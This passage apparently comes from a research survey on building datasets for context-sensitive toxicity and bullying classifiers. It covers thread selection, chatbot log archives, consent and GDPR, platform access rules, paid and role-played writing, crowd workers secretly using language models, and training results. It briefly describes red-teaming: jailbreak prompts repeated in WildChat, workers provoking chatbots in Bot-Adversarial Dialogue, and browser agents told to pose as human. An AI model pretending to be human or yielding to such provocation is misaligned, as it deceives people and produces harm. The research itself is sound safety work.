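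GPT-4o's F1 score on the toxicity question, averaged over both classes, was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels, scored 0.67. Humans labeled the test threads, but GPT-4o had a role in choosing them, so any toxic thread it rejected is missing from the test. The test may therefore make GPT-4o, and models trained on its labels, look better than they are.

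### Choosing by community, outcome or keyword

Vidgen and colleagues chose communities instead of individual threads for their Contextual Abuse Dataset. They collected 117 Reddit communities from lists of hateful forums, a news article and a year of posts in a group that monitors hate on Reddit. They excluded communities with a clear political ideology, those that abused only one group of people and those without recent activity, which left 16. They then sampled 1,394 threads from the 187,806 posted between February and July 2019, spreading the sample over communities and dates and limiting how much came from any one user.

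They chose this method because searching for keywords favours particular topics and authors. In a sample of communities, abusive and harmless entries should be more alike in subject, grammar and style, so a classifier can rely less on topic. But the method is less efficient, since 79.8% of the labels were "neutral" even in communities known for abuse.

The dataset also shows why context is useful. A classifier that Vidgen and colleagues trained on single entries caught 60.1% of the abuse against identity groups when raters could recognise it from the entry alone, but only 25.3% when they needed the earlier conversation.

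Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, chose conversations by how they ended. They wanted to know whether the start of a polite discussion on Wikipedia contains signs that it will end in a personal attack. They reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of talk pages and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Perspective scored every comment. The researchers looked for conversations that began with low scores and later contained a high one, written by one of the first two participants.
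2. Three crowd workers read each of 4,022 conversations and decided whether the last comment was a personal attack. They also had to name its target, so they had to read the whole exchange. The researchers kept the 14% on which all three saw an attack.
3. Other workers checked that the earlier comments were civil, which removed another 5%.
4. The researchers paired each remaining conversation with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, choosing the closest in time. They discarded any they couldn't pair.

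The result was 1,270 conversations. (The paper's figures of 582 talk pages with 1.1 pairs each imply about 635 pairs, though its wording could suggest 1,270.) Both halves of a pair concern the same article, so a classifier can't infer the label from the topic. But half of these conversations end in an attack, whereas only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so testing on this dataset can't measure how many false alarms a classifier would raise on Wikipedia. The dataset also leaves out attacks that Perspective missed or that crowd workers disagreed about, many of which may have depended on context.

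| Dataset | Starting point | Method of selection | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiREX | Reddit posts about 15 events | GPT-4o found toxicity in the thread | Toxicity that GPT-4o missed |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 16 Reddit communities | Sample spread over communities and dates | Abuse in political, single-target and banned communities |
| Conversations Gone Awry | Wikipedia talk pages | Perspective score, unanimous raters, matched pairs | Subtle or disputed attacks, and hostile openings |

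Keyword searches remain common. Yue and Vance's study includes a set of Reddit and Gab conversations that other researchers found by searching for hateful words. Those researchers retrieved whole conversations, so some of the harmful messages may contain no keyword. But the collection excludes any conversation without a keyword, however hostile it is.

Selection methods cannot recover content that disappeared before collection began. Reddit had already banned many of its most abusive communities when Vidgen and colleagues took their sample, so their dataset mostly contains abuse that Reddit tolerated. Moderators also remove individual comments, and users delete their own. The replies often stay up, so a dataset may contain an angry reply to an insult without the insult, and a rater could mistake the victim for the aggressor. Builders can reduce this problem by collecting comments soon after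 people post them or by excluding replies to missing comments, but either choice changes which conversations the dataset contains.

### Logs of conversations with chatbots

Several public archives contain real conversations with chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website and recorded the conversations of everyone who agreed. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did the same with 25 models on the website that hosted Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead searched the Internet Archive for the public links that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude create when a user shares a conversation.

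| Archive | Period | Conversations | Average turns | User turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1.04 million | 2.5 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1 million | 2.0 | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | 4.6 | 2.9% |

A turn here is one user message and the chatbot's answer. OpenAI has updated its moderation tool over the years, so small differences in the last column mean little.

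Many of these conversations contain hardly any context. About 59% of those in WildChat consist of a single turn, and only 3.7% have more than ten. The harmful material is also less varied than you might expect from the totals. Of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Many others repeat a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get round a chatbot's safety training, copied from the internet. Only 211 users sent one such prompt a total of 3,903 times.

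#### Who ends up in the archives

The people in these archives are real, but nobody chose them to represent chatbot users in general. WildChat was free and required no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests the service may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries without access to ChatGPT and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that WildChat's design may encourage sensitive or forbidden requests.

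A few heavy users can also dominate a log. Before analyzing a later release of WildChat, *Adopt $\neq$ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 network addresses and their 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 per address. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted.

LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records people trying out models. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined the dataset's 777,453 English conversations for hostility towards the chatbot. They describe the conversations as sessions in which users "probe and compare models", and warn against treating their figures as typical of everyday chatbot use.

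The share of conversations in which OpenAI's tool flagged the user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for one early Claude model to 7.21% for a small open model. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model could have provoked them. Models with little safety training seem to have attracted people who wanted to test them with hostile or explicit prompts. Harmful and harmless examples should therefore come from conversations with the same model on the same platform.

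The archive's moderation labels also need to be used with care. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 user turns that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that did not match their own list of hostile phrases. A language model classified only 8.1% of these as aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others were requests for offensive content, such as a racist joke. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to recognise offensive requests rather than abuse of the chatbot.

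The flagged user turns were also repetitive, and 37.4% were exact copies of earlier ones. The 6,403 turns that matched a jailbreak pattern contained only 2,199 different texts. If copies of a prompt appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by memorizing it. Builders should therefore remove duplicates before splitting the data.

ShareChat has nearly the opposite bias. People share conversations that they find useful, funny or impressive, and they probably keep embarrassing ones to themselves. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as one reason for the low rate of toxic messages. However, the users didn't know that researchers would read their conversations, so being studied can't have changed how they wrote. ShareChat is also unbalanced, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

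A builder who compares generated conversations with one of these archives can repeat the comparison with another that has different biases, to see which differences depend on the choice of archive.

### Consent, personal data and minors

The people in these datasets agreed to different things. WildChat's users had to agree twice to the collection and sharing of their data before they could chat. Users of the LMSYS website accepted terms of use that allowed the release. The people in ShareChat had made their conversations public, but nobody asked them about research. Vidgen and colleagues argued in 2021 that Reddit users, when they sign up, agree to let third parties use their posts, and that researchers don't need each user's consent if they keep the risk of harm low. They published invented examples instead of quotations because anyone can find the author of a real quotation with a search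 engine.

Consent to a release doesn't remove the risk of exposure. Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, telephone numbers and similar details, and replaced each network address with a *hash*, a code that can't easily be turned back into the address. But the same address always produces the same code, so the codes can link one person's conversations. On *WildVis* (2024), a public website for searching the archive, clicking on a code brings up the other conversations that share it. A user might ask for help with a CV in one conversation and describe a medical problem in another. If the CV still mentions an unusual job and a small town, a reader may be able to work out whose medical problem it is.

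Checks on the deletion software are incomplete. For ShareChat, a language model looked for personal details that remained after cleaning and flagged about 63,500 of 1.3 million messages. The researchers read a small sample of the flagged messages and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct, which they take as evidence that the cleaning worked well. At that rate, about 2,300 of the flagged messages would still contain personal details. Nobody checked the unflagged messages, so it is unknown how many details both the software and the model missed. Checking a random sample of those messages would be more informative.

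The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still treats such data as personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased unless erasure would seriously impair research. In practice the right is hard to use. WildChat's users had no accounts, so they would have difficulty proving which conversations are theirs. A ShareChat user who deletes a shared link doesn't delete the copies in the Internet Archive or the dataset. Once other people have downloaded a dataset, publishing a corrected version doesn't remove the copies they already have.

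Using real conversations is harder because some of the users may be minors. The operator of a website without accounts doesn't know its users' ages, and forums such as Reddit admit teenagers. Where a service relies on consent to process data, Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's permission for children under 16, though member states can lower that limit to 13. Builders can exclude conversations in which someone mentions their age or school year, but that will miss many minors and remove examples that a classifier for protecting children would need. Builders also need legal advice before storing the flagged text, because much of it is sexual and some countries, including Canada, have laws on child sexual abuse material that cover written text.

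#### Asking people for their own histories

Outside researchers can also ask users directly for their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their complete ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives everyone access to the data a company holds about them. After learning about the risks, they donated the histories to the researchers. A survey added demographic details that public archives can't provide. The volunteers came from a paid research panel, so they aren't a random sample either, and people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. But the conversations come from their normal use of ChatGPT, and researchers can follow one person over a long period.

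### Platform rules and researcher access

Reddit has tightened its rules since Vidgen and colleagues collected their data through Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts. In 2023 it cut off Pushshift's general access. Its 2023 Data API Terms give developers no right to train a machine-learning model on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. That wording covers small safety classifiers as well as large language models. Developers who use the API must also delete any posts that users have deleted from Reddit. Academics can apply for access through Reddit for Researchers.

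X forbids scraping without its written consent. Since June 2025, its Developer Agreement has also banned using X content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model". A classifier that only counts words seems to fall outside that ban, but one built by fine-tuning a large language model might not. Researchers who share a dataset of X posts normally publish the posts' IDs instead of the text. Others then have to download the posts again, and their copies lack any posts that users or moderators have since deleted. This respects deletions, but two teams can test classifiers on different versions of the same dataset.

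A dataset's licence doesn't settle these questions. ShareChat's licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify people, and Yan and colleagues add that users of the data must also follow each chatbot platform's terms. These terms change often, so a builder should keep a copy of those in force on the day of collection.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route that doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. The article has two parts:

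- Under paragraph 12, qualifying researchers can get data that is already public on the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.
- Under paragraph 4, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules for this took effect on October 29, 2025.

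Both parts cover only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. Studying how context changes the meaning of hate speech could qualify, but a company could not use either part to get training data for a product. Researchers may also have to work with non-public data inside a secure system and be unable to take the conversations out, so this access would rarely produce a dataset that others can download. Platforms also don't always provide the access that the law requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

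Companies that hold their own logs can sample recent conversations from the users their classifier will serve, follow an account over time and remove a conversation when its author deletes it. Anthropic sampled recent conversations to test its Constitutional Classifiers. Companies still need a legal basis for using the data and have to follow their own privacy policies. They also rarely let others see the logs. *Adopt $\neq$ Adapt* analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot but couldn't release them, so it repeated the analysis on WildChat. It warns that the results for individual users are much less reliable there, because Copilot identifies people by logins and cookies while WildChat has only hashed IP addresses. Outsiders can therefore test the method on public data but can't check the original finding.

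### What real conversations cost

| Cost | Forum threads | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Permission from the platform, or an older archive | Free to download, but expensive to create: the LMSYS website used several thousand hours of computing on high-end chips |
| Rarity of harm | About 1% of comments on Wikipedia, perhaps 0.1% on English-language social media | Roughly 3% to 6% of user turns flagged, mostly for sexual content |
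| Rater time | Three to seven minutes of work per entry in the Contextual Abuse Dataset | Long texts: about 740 tokens per turn in WildChat |
| Distress | Insults, threats and hatred | Mainly explicit sexual material |
| Legal review | Platform terms, deleted posts, quotations | Wording of consent, private details, minors |
| Ageing | Slang and references to old events | Answers from old models, outdated jailbreaks |

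The rarity of harmful comments has the largest effect on the cost of labelling. If 1% of comments are harmful, raters must read about 100,000 random comments to find 1,000 harmful ones. With three raters per comment and the five cents per judgement that Yu and colleagues paid, that costs $15,000, and ten times as much if the share is 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues used software to preselect conversations, and raters confirmed 14% of them. At that rate, finding 1,000 cases would take only about 21,400 judgements, or $1,070, although raters should be paid more than five cents to read a whole conversation. Context-sensitive cases are harder to find with either method, since context changed the label of only 5.2% of random Wikipedia comments.

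Careful labels take far more time than crowd judgements. For the Contextual Abuse Dataset, 12 raters trained for four weeks and then worked 10 to 20 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 1,440 to 2,880 hours for 26,550 entries, not counting the training or the expert who led their discussions. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, each entry would cost between $0.80 and $1.60, compared with 15 cents for three crowd judgements. The raters also had weekly meetings, regular individual conversations and access to counselling, which none of them used. Schouten and colleagues let their student raters stop whenever the material became too much, and a builder who does the same has to budget for raters stopping.

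Real conversations also go out of date. The Contextual Abuse Dataset includes the phrase "orange man bad", which people used to mock Donald Trump's opponents, although it looks like an insult to Trump. Vidgen and colleagues report that raters noticed such meanings only after going through the data several times. A rater who hasn't seen the phrase before would probably mislabel it, and a classifier trained in 2026 gains little from learning it.

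Chatbot logs age in a second way, because half of each conversation comes from a model that companies later replace. The share of toxic answers in WildChat fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. Nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with one version of Vicuna, an open model from that year. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the users' prompts and having other models write new answers. That works for a single question, but in a longer conversation the user's second message responds to the old answer and may not make sense after a new one.

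## Paying people to write the context

Some conversations, such as private chats in which 12-year-olds bully a classmate, are almost impossible to collect from a platform. A dataset builder can instead ask people to write them. The builder then chooses the subject, as with generated context, but the words still come from people. However, the writers know they are taking part in a study, and some now have a language model do the writing.

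### Teenagers acting out bullying

The ten bullying chats that Kazemi and colleagues compared with generated ones come from an Italian project. In 2018, Sprugnoli and colleagues had 70 pupils aged 12 and 13 act out bullying in WhatsApp groups. Each pupil played the victim, a bully or a supporter of one side, and each chat started from one of four scenarios. Two of the scenarios were the ballet performance and the dancing video. In the third, a high-achieving pupil reports classmates for bringing cigarettes to school. In the fourth, a hard-working pupil's mother persuades the teachers to give everyone more homework.

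Experts then labelled the messages by role and type of abuse. *SynBullying* reports that they marked 664 of the 2,192 messages (30%) as harmful. By comparison, only about 5% of the English posts that Van Hee and colleagues collected from the social network ASK.fm contained bullying. Role play therefore produces far more harmful material per message, though the two projects didn't count harm in exactly the same way.

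The pupils wrote in Italian, and Kazemi and colleagues used an English translation by professional linguists. A teenager and two cyberbullying specialists checked the 130 messages of the homework scenario. The specialist who spoke Italian found 11 poor word choices. For example, "Parla lei", a jibe that means roughly "look who's talking", had become "She is talking". The specialists also thought that the original labels missed some sarcasm, such as "Maybe you discover that you like reading and studying", which was labelled harmless but sounded like mockery in the thread.

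This indirect hostility is one reason to have people write the conversations. Their mistakes are another, but the translation removed some of them. One pupil wrote "ai" instead of "hai" ("you have") and another wrote "tuttti" instead of "tutti", but both messages are spelled correctly in English. Italian also usually leaves out subject pronouns, so the translators had to add many uses of "I" and "you". Some of the differences in pronoun use between the teenagers and the language models may therefore come from the translation.

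Kazemi and colleagues call these chats "authentic", although their review of earlier work lists the corpus among those with limited "ecological validity", meaning resemblance to real life. Teenagers wrote the messages, but nobody was trying to hurt a real victim. The pupils had assigned roles, so they had little reason to change sides or stay silent, as real bystanders often do. They also didn't have to live with the consequences of what they wrote. Each chat covers a single episode, whereas bullying usually involves repeated attacks.

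These limits weaken any comparison that uses the teenagers' chats as the reference. The language models worked from the same scenarios and kinds of role, so behaviour that the setting discouraged in the teenagers is probably also missing from the generated chats. The two sets could look similar even if neither resembles real bullying.

### Provoking a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) hired crowd workers in the United States to talk naturally with several chatbots while trying to provoke offensive or otherwise unsafe replies. The resulting dataset is called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The worker wrote first, and each conversation had about 14 messages in total. After each chatbot reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and estimated how many people would find it unsafe. Three other workers then checked the labels.

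The dataset contains 78,874 messages in 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages were labelled offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. Researchers still use it. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the development data for a competition that covered chatbot safety.

Many of the replies are harmful only in context. When one person wrote "Women belong in the home", a chatbot answered "They sure do", which would be harmless after most other messages. Xu and colleagues trained one classifier on single messages and another on each message with the three before it. The second had an F1 score of 80.6 for offensive messages, compared with 76.6 for the first.

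Conversations between people would be a poor substitute for this data. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the paper, cites research showing that people swear more and are more aggressive with chatbots than with people. But the workers' task was to cause trouble, so the dataset can't show how often ordinary users do.

Workers trying to get an offensive reply also had a reason to start with an insult, because the chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages but to only 12.9% of the safe ones. More than 42% of the conversations contain at least three offensive messages or inappropriate questions from the worker. Hate speech and other offensive remarks without profanity were more common than swearing.

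Small details of the instructions can leak the label, even when people write the conversations. *LaMDA* (2022) reproduces similar instructions, which Google gave to the people who tested its LaMDA chatbot. Testers had to try to provoke the chatbot in every exchange without revealing real personal information. If it gave an unsafe reply in the first five exchanges, they stopped after the fifth. If it had given none after ten, they ended the conversation. The chatbot would therefore have behaved well in most ten-exchange conversations, and a classifier trained on whole conversations could learn to judge them by length. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue avoids this problem because its conversations have a fixed length.

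### Writing the missing comment

Role play and provocation produce whole conversations, so the builder can't choose the exact statement to be judged. Having people write the context for a given statement, as Suvarna and colleagues recommend, would solve this. They neither describe a procedure nor test one, so there are no results to report yet. A builder could try the following:

1. Show a writer a statement such as "Keep the hell out" and ask for the comment before it and the reply after it.
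2. Have the same writer produce a version in which the statement is harmful and one in which it is harmless, with similar lengths and no changes to the statement.
3. Have other people judge whether each version is believable.
4. Have a separate group label the statement in context without knowing which label the writer intended.

The closest published evidence comes from *CASE-Bench*, where contexts revised by hand worked better than GPT-4o's. However, researchers who knew exactly what the contexts had to achieve did the revising, and paid writers may do less well.

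Human writers can leave clues to the label in their wording, as SNLI's crowd workers did, so human-written contexts need the context-only test too. Giving each writer different examples should help, because they will be less likely to copy the same words.

A person who writes both sides of an exchange may also make it too tidy, because they already know what the next comment will be. In role play, as in a real group chat, people misunderstand each other, ignore questions and react to jokes they didn't expect.

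### Distress and ethics review

Suvarna and colleagues warned their raters about the content and gave them a guide to mental health resources. An ethics board reviewed the study and classified it as exempt. Writing abuse may affect people differently from reading it, so someone building a dataset can't assume that a board will treat the two tasks alike. Writers should also be able to skip a statement without losing pay.

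The risks depend on who receives the insults. A worker who provokes a chatbot is attacking software, but may have to read offensive replies. In a school role play, the pupil who plays the victim receives insults from classmates, some of which may be close to the truth. Researchers who work with children normally need the parents' permission and the children's agreement. They should also watch the chats, let pupils leave at any time and talk with them afterwards.

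### A budget for 4,000 contexts

Suppose a builder wants 4,000 contexts, each with one comment before the statement and one after it. The example below uses these assumptions:

- **Pay:** Everyone earns $16 an hour, the minimum that Suvarna and colleagues paid.
- **Failures:** People reject 14.6% of the contexts, as they did in *ModelCitizens*, so the builder needs 4,684 to end up with 4,000. The rate for human-written contexts is unknown, so the example uses the same one.
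- **Writing:** A person needs four minutes per context, which is a guess. A language model costs one cent per context.
- **Checking:** Three people check each context for 30 seconds.
- **Labelling:** Six people label each accepted post, as in *ModelCitizens*, and also take 30 seconds each.

The 30-second figure is a rough estimate based on data from *ModelCitizens*. Its 828 raters gave about 49 ratings each, and a session lasted 25 to 28 minutes. If each rater completed one session, a rating took about half a minute.

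| | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 4,684 contexts | $4,996 | $47 |
| Checking them | $1,874 | $1,874 |
| Labelling 4,000 posts | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Total | $10,070 | $5,121 |

Human writing costs about 100 times as much as generation, but a human-written dataset costs only about twice as much overall, because both versions need the same checks and labels. The total for human writing depends most on the time per context, and would be about $7,600 at two minutes and $15,100 at eight. These figures leave out platform fees and the researchers' time, which could be considerable for both methods.

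### Writers who use language models

The extra $5,000 or so is wasted if the writers paste in text from a chatbot, because the builder then has generated context anyway and doesn't know which model or prompt produced it. The pasted text could also leak the label in a new way. If chatbots refuse to write the hostile versions or tone them down, writers may use chatbots mainly for the harmless ones, and a classifier could learn to treat machine-like text as a sign of harmlessness. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the way some generators have softened harmful content.

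How common the problem is depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with several open-ended questions. They suspected that 8% of participants from Prolific had used a language model, compared with 83.7% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is much too large to be chance.

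The researchers could not confirm who had used a model. They recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, browser tab switches and any text participants copied or pasted, then looked for suspicious patterns. Copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign. Suspected answers were also longer and more detailed. The count includes people who only used a model to correct their grammar. Those corrections matter more in a dataset meant to contain people's natural mistakes than in an opinion survey.

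Other researchers have noticed the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Fourteen had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Only five had used automatic detectors, which are unreliable, especially on short texts. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

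#### Preventing and detecting it

Asking people not to use AI is easy, but there is little evidence that it is enough. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 participants of using AI, compared with four of 50 without the request. A difference that small could easily be chance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Prolific participants were also explicitly told not to use outside language models, but some pasted in text that the researchers judged a language model had probably written.

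Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected chatbot use but made the answers worse. Workers can still retype a chatbot's answer, and the builder loses the paste records, which are the most useful evidence of chatbot use. A builder may learn more by allowing pasting and recording it, provided the consent form explains what the software records, as Xu and Malkin's did.

Browser agents, which can complete a whole survey on their own, are a newer risk. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025. In their own tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend asking directly about AI use. This is less likely to work if the user has told the agent to pretend to be human.

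No single sign is proof, because an honest writer may work quickly or paste in a draft from another program. Builders can pay everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, and leave the suspect contexts out of the dataset. If 8% of the contexts in the budget above were suspect, replacing them would cost about $430. If 83.7% were suspect, as on Mechanical Turk, builders would have to pay for about six contexts to keep one, and the writing would cost about $30,700 instead of $4,996.

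Participants in supervised role play would probably find it harder to have a language model write their messages, since they have to answer each other within seconds. The Italian chats and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their participants are very unlikely to have used one.

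## Training on generated, real and mixed data: results on real conversations

Generated conversations can be unrealistic or repetitive, and their labels can be wrong or too easy to guess. These faults matter in practice to the extent that they make a classifier trained on such conversations worse at judging real ones. Testing the classifier on generated conversations can't measure this, because the test data have the same faults as the training data. For instance, if the generator never writes counter speech, the test can't measure whether the classifier mislabels it.

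Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, trained classifiers on generated bullying chats. The classifiers often scored above 90% on generated messages kept out of training, but the main figure for real messages was 75.8%. The researchers suggest that the generated messages may be less varied or express harm more clearly than real ones. Similarly, the reward for Wu and Khatua's user simulator rose steadily on generated replies but barely moved on real ones.

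### Setting up a fair comparison

To find out what generated data cost or add, a builder trains two classifiers that differ only in their training data:

1. Start from the same model and use the same training settings, the same number of examples and the same share of harmful ones.
2. Test both classifiers on real conversations with human labels. No conversation should be partly in the training data and partly in the test.
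3. Train each classifier several times with different random seeds, then report the average and the spread.
4. Include the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

Repeated runs reduce the noise from training, but not the noise from a small test set. If two classifiers give different answers on a share *d* of *n* test statements, the 95% margin around the difference in their accuracy is roughly

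1.96 × √(d / n).

When answers differ on a fifth of the 439 statements, the margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,900 statements.

Generated examples are cheaper than real ones, so a builder with a fixed budget may prefer to compare what the same money buys instead of equal numbers of examples. Both comparisons are fair. But if a study changes the amount of data, the labels and the source of the text all at once, readers can't tell which of them made the difference.

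### What training on *ModelCitizens* achieved

Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 6,153 posts from their dataset and tested it on the remaining 669. About 63% of the posts in the full dataset have generated context. The table shows the model's scores before and after this training.

| Test set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ModelCitizens*, all posts | Accuracy | 64.3 | 75.2 |
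| *ModelCitizens*, all posts | F1 | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| *ModelCitizens*, posts with generated context | Accuracy | 59.2 | 74.5 |
| Counter-Context, real Reddit comments | F1 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| HateModerate, based on Facebook's rules | F1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| ToxiGen | F1 | 70.1 | 74.2 |

On posts with generated context, the trained model beat every other model in the comparison. The next best were OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 65.2%, though both are now old. Before training, Llama did no better on these posts than always answering "not toxic", which would be right about 60% of the time.

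Counter-Context is a Reddit dataset of hate and counter speech by Yu, Blanco and Hong. It is the most important test here because people wrote both the statements and the context. The improvement was 4.1 points on Counter-Context, compared with 15.3 on generated context. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of the benefit disappeared on real conversations.

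Accuracy counts every correct answer, while F1 ignores harmless posts that the classifier labels correctly. The appendix gives F1 for the whole *ModelCitizens* test set, where the improvement was 7.1 points, much closer to 4.1. The paper gives no separate F1 score for the posts with generated context. F1 also depends on how common harm is. A classifier that called everything harmful would score 57 on a set where 40% of posts are toxic, but only 44 if 28% are hateful, as in the full Reddit data. This may explain part of the lower score on Reddit.

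The labels also differ, because *ModelCitizens* uses toxicity scores from ingroup raters, while the Reddit labels record whether crowd workers judged each reply to be hate. The model could therefore have learned what Suvarna and colleagues intended and still have disagreed with the Reddit raters.

The *ModelCitizens* test may also have been too easy. A statement can appear in *ModelCitizens* three times, once alone and once with each context. The paper reports no overlap between the training and test sets, but it doesn't specify whether the same statement could appear in both with different contexts.

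None of the experiments isolates the effect of the generated context, because training also gave the model new human labels and practice with ToxiGen's style of writing. Suvarna and colleagues found that ingroup labels gave an accuracy of 75.2% and outgroup labels 72.3%, and that more training data helped. But they never trained a version without the contexts, so human labels on bare statements might have improved results on Reddit just as much. A simple test would be to train one copy of the model on 2,000 statements alone and another on the same statements in context, each with the labels people gave in that condition, and compare the two on the Reddit comments.

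### Generated bullying chats as training data

*Synthetic vs. Gold* makes the strongest case for generated data. Its researchers worked with a European company that builds child-protection software for phones. The software has to check every message, and running a large language model each time would be too expensive, so the company needs a small classifier trained on the way children write. Real examples are hard to collect.

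The test set consists of 439 messages from the Italian teenagers' role play. Kazemi and colleagues first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,314 other messages from the same chats, with the experts' labels. They then tried two substitutes:

- **Generated text:** GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 wrote new chats from the teenagers' four scenarios. The researchers kept the same mix of scenarios as in the real data, and used between one and two times as many messages.
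- **Model labels:** BERT trained on the teenagers' own messages, but a language model replaced the experts as labeller.

They trained BERT at least 45 times in each setting because the averages were still shifting between 25 and 35 runs. The table shows average accuracy on the real test messages, including results from training on smaller amounts of real data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
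| None (always answering "harmless") | 69.7% |
| 20% of the real messages, human labels | 73.7% |
| Generated text | 75.8% |
| Real messages, model labels | 79.1% |
| 50% of the real messages, human labels | 79.4% |
| 80% of the real messages, human labels | 80.4% |
| All the real messages, human labels | 81.5% |

The paper describes the 75.8% from generated chats as close to the 81.5% from real messages with human labels. Measured from the 69.7% reached without training, the generated chats produced about half as much improvement as the real messages with human labels, and real messages with model labels produced about 80% as much. Based on interpolation between the rows of the table, training on the generated chats worked about as well as training on roughly 400 real messages with human labels. Model labels on all the real messages worked about as well as human labels on half of them.

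This result is still useful to the company, which could build a working classifier without collecting any children's messages for training and would need real messages only for testing. If it can get real messages but can't afford to label them, using a model to label them seems to reduce performance only slightly. If the two classifiers disagree on a fifth of the 439 test messages, the 2.4-point gap is within the margin of error, but the 5.7-point gap for generated text is outside it.

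The real training data probably had an unfair advantage. The training, validation and test sets each contain 30.3% harmful messages, which suggests that the researchers split the data by message rather than by chat. If so, the classifier trained on real messages was tested on the same teenagers and quarrels it was trained on, and its lead might shrink with a new group of teenagers. The generated chats also had an advantage, though a smaller one, because they used the same scenarios as the test set.

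Better generators might also narrow the gap, since GPT-4o toned the bullying down and Grok exaggerated it.

GPT-4o labelled chats better than it wrote them. For *SynBullying*, Kazemi and colleagues gave it whole chats from the role play, and its labels matched the experts' on 83.3% of messages. The kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.69 between human labellers in earlier work. GPT-4o missed 116 harmful messages and flagged 249 harmless ones. A classifier trained on such labels would probably flag too many harmless messages.

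However, the models in *Synthetic vs. Gold* labelled each message in isolation, and BERT also received one message at a time. The generated conversations served only as a source of single messages, so the results can't show whether a classifier learns to use context from them.

Other evidence on generated text is mixed. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that small detectors trained on hate speech generated from personas performed nearly as well as commercial language models on four outside benchmarks. But generated data did worse than human data in Pletenev and colleagues' detoxification experiments and in Checkervarty's experiments with probes. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between chatbots' responses to 184 real forum posts and to model-written rewrites of them, but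 the study did not test either as training data.

### Adding generated examples for rare harms

A builder with some real conversations can generate more to cover what is missing. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations between young people and chatbots. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 exported their chat histories and chose what to share. The researchers cut the 344 shared conversations into 3,999 *snippets*, each a single exchange between the user and the chatbot, and labelled 918 of them risky.

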